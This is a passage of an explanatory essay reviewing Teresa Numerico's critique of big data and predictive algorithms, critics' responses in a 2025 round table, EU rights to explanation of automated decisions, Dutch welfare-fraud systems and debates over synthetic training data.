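### When a prediction becomes an instruction

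Numerico argues that a prediction made by someone with power is also, to some extent, a prescription. She draws on Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns's 2013 account of "algorithmic governmentality", in which institutions collect data automatically and use them to influence behaviour before it happens. A law tells people what they must not do, and they can read it, break it or campaign against it. Under algorithmic governmentality, nobody announces a rule, so the procedure looks neutral.

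A prediction can then produce its own evidence. Suppose that two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but the police have always sent six patrols to the first and four to the second. Each patrol records 20 offences a month, which makes 120 in the first district and 80 in the second. A program that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded offences will again send six and four. The records will match its forecast every month, even though there is as much dealing in one district as in the other.

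This happens because the police find drug dealing where they look for it. Murders usually come to light regardless of where the police patrol, so a forecast of murders is less likely to confirm itself in this way.

Numerico writes in *Pólemos* that predictive methods inevitably make their predictions come true, even when the suggestions are random. The evidence she gives doesn't support "inevitably", because how an institution uses a prediction matters more than the fact that it made one. Her own examples in 2025 include a program that estimates which pupils will drop out of school. If a teacher gives extra help to a pupil who is expected to drop out, and that help keeps the pupil in school, the prediction turns out false because the teacher acted on it.

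### Who answers for the decision

Numerico gives several reasons why a person who loses a benefit may get no answer when they ask who decided this and why. Companies keep their code secret, there is too much data for anyone to read, and even specialists only partly understand how the program reached its result. In 2025 she adds the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that no one can separate their responsibilities.

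Decision-makers can hide behind this opacity, according to the publisher's summary of *Big data e algoritmi. Prospettive critiche* (2021). Numerico quotes Norbert Wiener's earlier warning that a man who throws his responsibility onto a machine will "find it coming back seated on the whirlwind".

Reviewing Aurélie Jean's book in March 2021, Numerico argued that even moral programmers could not solve the problem, because there is no optimal solution for a program to find where many interests conflict. Someone has to choose between the interests, and in her view automation must not hide who made that choice.

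But automation can sometimes make a decision easier to examine. A program can process the same file twice with one detail changed to test whether that detail affects the result, while an official's hunch leaves no record. Secrecy and complexity also call for different remedies. A court can order a company to reveal a formula, but disclosure doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand a rule that a program derived from millions of examples.

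### The right to an explanation

Numerico's demand that people receive explanations now has a firmer basis in European law than it had in 2021. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It allows them in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the person affected can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

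The Court of Justice settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a bad credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, invoked trade secrecy and told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied even indicated that her credit was very good.

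The judges held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result in her case. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. This closely resembles the complaint about *latinorum*, the Latin of Manzoni's priest.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions that a company could explain a result by telling people how far different data about them would have changed it. Even if nobody can state the program's rule, the company can do this by running the program again with, say, a higher income. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

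This gives the customer less than Numerico asks for. Suppose the company tells the customer that she would have got the contract if she had lived in another district. She now understands the decision and may be able to contest it, but she still doesn't know why her address should count at all or who decided that it should. According to the summary of the book, explanations should be "shared" as well as explicit, which suggests that the people concerned should have some part in discussing the criteria.

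Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right when a decision about them is based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and welfare. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a human official made the final decision.

It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. According to the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The Portuguese law firm VdA gives the same new date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date may not have moved. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so a rejected applicant may struggle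 to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

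## How was the book received, and what do its critics say?

Francesco Antonelli reviewed the book in June 2021 for *il manifesto*, a left-wing daily that has also published Numerico's articles. He praised the book's close analysis and the enormous number of documents behind it, and thought it necessary to strip big data of its myths. By then, the pandemic had moved much of people's work and leisure online in less than two years.

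In his reading, big data and algorithms spread an extreme pragmatism and a naive realism. By pragmatism he means acting on correlations without asking why they hold. A company is naively realist if, for example, it takes its personnel records for a complete picture of its employees. (Pragmatism as a school of philosophy is less crude. Its founder, Charles Peirce, also gave abduction its name, and abduction is a search for explanations.)

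Antonelli raises no objections, but his closing question is difficult for Numerico. He says the book contrasts the vision of a world dominated by powers that hide behind machines with the flaws and contradictions that still prevent it. He asks how long they will prevent it and whether anyone will notice when they stop. An argument that relies on the flaws of current systems gets weaker as the systems improve. Numerico's points about who sets a system's goal and who answers for the result don't have this weakness.

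Other reviews are hard to find. The book's later influence appears mainly in academic writing, including Numerico's own. *Per una genealogia critica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Numerico, 2024) reworks parts of the book's first chapter for the journal of the Corte dei conti, the court that audits Italy's public spending.

### The 2025 round table

The most detailed criticism came four years after the book. In June 2024 Numerico gave a talk at the annual seminar of the journal *Rassegna Italiana di Sociologia*. The journal published a written version in 2025, in the round table that Semi edited, with three responses and Numerico's reply. The responses were by Paola Rudan and Laura Sartori, who teach at the University of Bologna, and Tiziano Bonini, who teaches at the University of Siena.

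All three were responding to the 2025 article. Only Rudan cites the book, on a single point. Most of their objections therefore apply to the book only where it makes the same argument as the article.

The article puts more weight on economic value. Numerico compares digital records with print. The printing press multiplied copies, but a person still had to read them. A computer can process the records it stores, so a company that holds them can also control how they are interpreted.

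Numerico connects this with data colonialism, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's argument that companies now take data about people's lives as colonial powers once took land. The comparison is imperfect because a farmer can't farm land that has been taken, while two friends remain friends after a company records their messages. The friends do lose control over the record and what others do with it.

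### Where offensive categories come from

Numerico's example of the power to classify is ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li created to train and test image recognition. In 2019, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen showed that some of its categories for people were offensive. According to Numerico, the maintainers then removed the classifications of people from the searchable archive. She objects that this doesn't guarantee the categories have disappeared from the systems.

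Rudan thinks this example makes the problem look like one person's choice of a bad label when a fairer one was available. In her view, such categories come from a long history of domination. Women are not subordinate by nature, but centuries of subordination have shaped how people, including those who label data, see them. She says better programming can correct some discriminatory results but can't solve the political problem.

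The origin of ImageNet's labels supports her view. The insults among them were in the language before anyone attached them to photographs. ImageNet's developers took the labels from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton researchers began in the 1980s.

But Rudan is a little unfair to the article, in which Numerico also attributes biased models to a historical tendency towards inequality. Antonelli's review suggests the book makes a similar connection. He reports that programmers and platform owners, who are mostly white, male and well off, make choices that serve existing power relations.

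Sartori's Dutch examples show why both views matter. She writes that the Dutch government and tax authority used an automated system from 2014 to 2021 to look for fraud among households that received help with rent and bills. Rotterdam used a separate system from 2017 to 2021. Sartori blames the criteria and the lack of checks on performance more than the data. The systems treated gender, migration background and knowledge of Dutch as signs that someone was likely to commit fraud. Officials could have left out the language criterion, so individual choice mattered. But it was no accident that they suspected migrants rather than some other group.

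In the reply, Numerico accepts that the problem goes beyond biased training data and calls for public criticism of objective functions too. This answers Rudan only in part, because a city could change what its program maximises and still employ officials who distrust migrants.

### How data become valuable

Rudan's one objection to the book itself is to Numerico's claim that data have value only within the database that connects them (pp. 75–76). Rudan finds this too general to account for the link between data and profit. It explains why a million records are more useful than one, but not who earns money from them or at whose expense.

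She points to platforms that match households with domestic workers. These platforms profit from the idea that women are naturally suited to care, while their profiles and ratings devalue the work of Black and migrant women. If prejudiced clients give a migrant cleaner low scores, for example, the data directly affect her income, because she may have to accept lower pay to get work.

Bonini's broader complaint is that the 2025 article mentions value several times but has no structured analysis of accumulation and exploitation. He cites the geographers Jamie Peck and Rachel Phillips, who regard the search for monopoly as a recurrent feature of capitalism rather than an invention of platforms. He also asks for more attention to the people who collect, label and check data, who are mostly in poorer countries and some of whom are refugees or live in slums.

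Sartori makes the same point with the Kenyan workers who labelled data for OpenAI. (She dates the revelation to 2020 and gives their pay as $2.50 an hour. *Time* magazine broke the story in January 2023 and reported take-home pay of roughly $1.30 to $2. The workers were labelling abusive text for a safety filter, not all of ChatGPT's training data.)

Numerico agrees with Bonini that platforms continue older forms of capitalism, but adds that they find it easier to build monopolies because they control the connection between buyers and sellers. A booking site owns no hotel rooms. Suppose it takes €15 of every €100 that guests pay. If a room stays empty, the site misses a commission, but the hotel still has to pay its staff and its loan. A hotel that gets most of its guests through the site can't easily leave. Numerico calls the owners of such platforms exploiters "squared", because they impose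 rules on others while escaping regulation themselves. (She traces the investor Peter Thiel's remark that competition is for losers to a 2007 essay. It comes from an article he published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2014.)

This explains how a platform profits from being an intermediary, but a site could charge the same commission while keeping very little data about its guests. Rudan's question about the value of data therefore remains unanswered.

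Numerico had come closer to an answer a few months earlier in *I tycoon sono allergici alle regole* (2025), where she argues that technology companies, short of profitable products, want the state as a large customer. Once a public service automates its decisions with one company's system, the company gets the contract money and the data, and the service is no longer free to change supplier.

Bonini's objection is therefore fairer as a criticism of the 2025 article than of Numerico's work as a whole. Antonelli had also found a discussion of platform capitalism in the book, though a newspaper review isn't enough to judge how thorough that discussion is.

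### Whether democratic control still works

In *Intelligenza artificiale e algoritmi*, Numerico (2019) already wanted citizens to choose democratically which technical systems best serve society. Rudan replies that neoliberal politics has made such democratic control largely ineffective. She argues that it presupposes citizens who form their own opinions and then judge those in power, whereas platforms sort people into separate groups and influence what each group sees. In her view, only collective action across these groups could change this.

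Rudan supports this with a comparison to Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, who held that no planner could know enough to run an economy. She says he used this ignorance to discredit any collective action against the market. Numerico's claim that nobody knows all the variables in social life sounds similar, and it could be used to argue against a welfare state as well as a fraud detector.

The two cases differ, though, because a state can pay a benefit to everyone below a certain income without forecasting what any of them will do. Numerico's argument counts against penalties that depend on such forecasts, but not against that kind of benefit. She doesn't make this distinction in her reply, where she calls Rudan's perspective fertile and moves on to the supply of data.

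Rudan also lists "the universality of knowledge" among the conditions that Numerico sets for democratic control. This is a misreading, since Numerico ends her article by saying that people must give up the universality of knowledge.

Events in the Netherlands suggest that control is weak but not gone. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a national system that combined official records to find likely fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. In January 2021 the government resigned after tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Judges, journalists and members of parliament could still act, but only after families had spent years in debt.

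Sartori suggests involving people earlier, through participatory design, in which everyone with a stake in a system helps to shape it. This would make the "shared" explanations called for in the publisher's summary of the book somewhat more concrete. For example, benefit claimants in Rotterdam could have asked why their command of Dutch mattered before the city used it against them. Sartori doesn't say who would choose the participants or what would happen if officials overruled them, and Numerico doesn't discuss the proposal in her reply.

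### Bonini on novelty and education

Bonini also says that the 2025 article's critique of neutrality adds nothing new, because media scholars and sociologists of technology already widely accept it, though he calls the emphasis on abduction original. Tusini, Bennato and Dentale's introduction to a recent Italian collection, *Dati e algoritmi tra disuguaglianze e resistenze* (2026), supports his point about neutrality. It starts from the premise that the choices behind data are never neutral and cites dozens of studies of the resulting inequalities.

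The objection applies to the book too, at least among specialists, since Bowker and Star published their study of classification 22 years earlier. But officials can keep treating a score as objective long after sociologists have stopped, as the Dutch cases show. In her reply, Numerico doesn't claim novelty. She says that refuting the supposed infallibility of these systems is the contribution she can make, and that it doesn't exclude trade union action or other struggles.

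Bonini also wishes the book included a history of datafication. He recommends Colin Koopman's *How We Became Our Data* (2019), which begins well before computers, with birth certificates, social security numbers and personality tests. Numerico has written a good deal of history, including in the article for the Corte dei conti, but it mostly concerns ideas about intelligent machines. Koopman writes about the paperwork that first turned people into records, and Numerico doesn't address that history in her reply.

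Bonini's most practical criticism is that the article's concluding call for education in critical thinking is vague and potentially paternalistic. He writes that social scientists will not teach the public to criticise AI and can at most educate themselves. He would rather they learn from people who already resist. In *Algorithms of Resistance* (2024), he and Emiliano Treré describe gig workers who can't define an algorithm but have found ways to get around one.

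Numerico accepts much of this. She replies that action can be effective without theory, but that the two can strengthen each other, and that regulation, education and practical action belong to one strategy. Her reply removes the paternalism, but her position is still vague because she doesn't say who should teach what to whom.

Bonini's alternative also has limits. A courier who receives 30 orders a day can refuse some and see what the app does next, but someone whose benefit stops once can't experiment this way and still needs an explanation.

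### Will the data run out?

In her reply to Rudan, Numerico argues that AI systems are fragile because they need so much data that they may run out of it. She adds that developers can't train new generative models only on synthetic data (data generated by other programs) because the results would inevitably get worse.

The first claim rests partly on a 2024 projection by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that developers would be using the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. The limit may be real, but it applies to one kind of data, and new models are still improving even though 2026 is almost over.

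For the second claim, Numerico cites an experiment that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a language model on text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Quality fell because rare things tend to disappear. Suppose one text in 100 is in a minority dialect, and a model that has learned this proportion writes 100 texts. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is

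0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If that happens, a second model trained only on these texts sees no examples of the dialect, and neither does any later model. But when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

In the January 2025 essay, Numerico herself describes a successful use of machine-generated text. She reports OpenAI's accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its model on ChatGPT's answers, which she considers more than likely, and says the model rivalled ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek also used human text, so this case doesn't show whether a model can be trained successfully on synthetic text alone. In November 2025, however, the French company Pleias released small language models that it had trained entirely on synthetic text.

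The word "impossible" is therefore wrong, but Pleias generated its text from Wikipedia articles, using programs trained on human writing. This supports Numerico's more general point that AI depends on human work, though it gives critics no reason to expect a shortage of data to stop these systems.

Synthetic data may be a greater problem for Numerico if they work. In the *Book of Abstracts* (2026) from a conference of the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (SIpEIA), the legal scholar Valentina Cavani warns that synthetic data can bring bias back at a deeper level. For example, a bank with few records of women who run businesses could use a program to generate more. The program would base the new records on what it already rates as plausible, and the bank might then believe it had corrected the imbalance.

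### Numerico's work since the book

Numerico's later writing narrows the thesis in one respect. In the 2025 article, Numerico accepts that AI can be useful in many fields and concentrates on predictions about people. In the January 2025 essay, Numerico says that statistics work better on phenomena more stable than social and psychological ones, and gives reducing water waste as an example of a useful project. This narrower thesis fits AI's success in forecasting hurricanes better than a general attack on correlation would.

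She has also become more specific about what to do. In the article for the Corte dei conti, she asks politicians to decide which tasks machines can perform alone, which require close cooperation with people, and which only people should perform. In *Prove di memoria artificiale*, Numerico (2024) gives a further reason for making this decision democratically. People rework their memories each time they recall them, whereas a database returns the same record every time. If institutions use such records to predict the future, people who suffered injustice will suffer from it again.

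Numerico's newest statement is her abstract for the SIpEIA conference, held in Rome in February 2026. Its title begins "Predictions as prescriptions", an idea already present in 2021. In the abstract of the *Trópos* article, she warned of what would follow "if the predictions have normative effects". In 2026 she writes, without the "if", that predictions about social life produce an "intrinsically prescriptive environment". This stronger wording has the same problem as her earlier "inevitably", because a teacher who helps a pupil who is predicted to drop out can prove the prediction wrong.

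The more important change concerns ownership. In 2021 Numerico mainly questioned whether automated interpretations could be objective. She now also fears that private, for-profit companies are taking over the creation of knowledge, which had been a public, collective activity, and that outsiders will lose the means to check the results. Private ownership doesn't always prevent such checks. Google developed its hurricane model, but anyone can compare its forecasts with the storms' actual paths. Outsiders can't check a company's secret credit scores this way, because both the scores and the repayment records belong to the company or its clients.

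In her round-table reply, Numerico also announced an article for the *Rivista Italiana di Filosofia Politica* on platform capitalism and the "extraction and abstraction of common resources". She cites it for the claim that machines that work only on digital traces have no access to the people and things behind them, so they can't check whether the traces are right. The title suggests that she will connect this older argument about knowledge with the economic questions that Rudan and Bonini raised.
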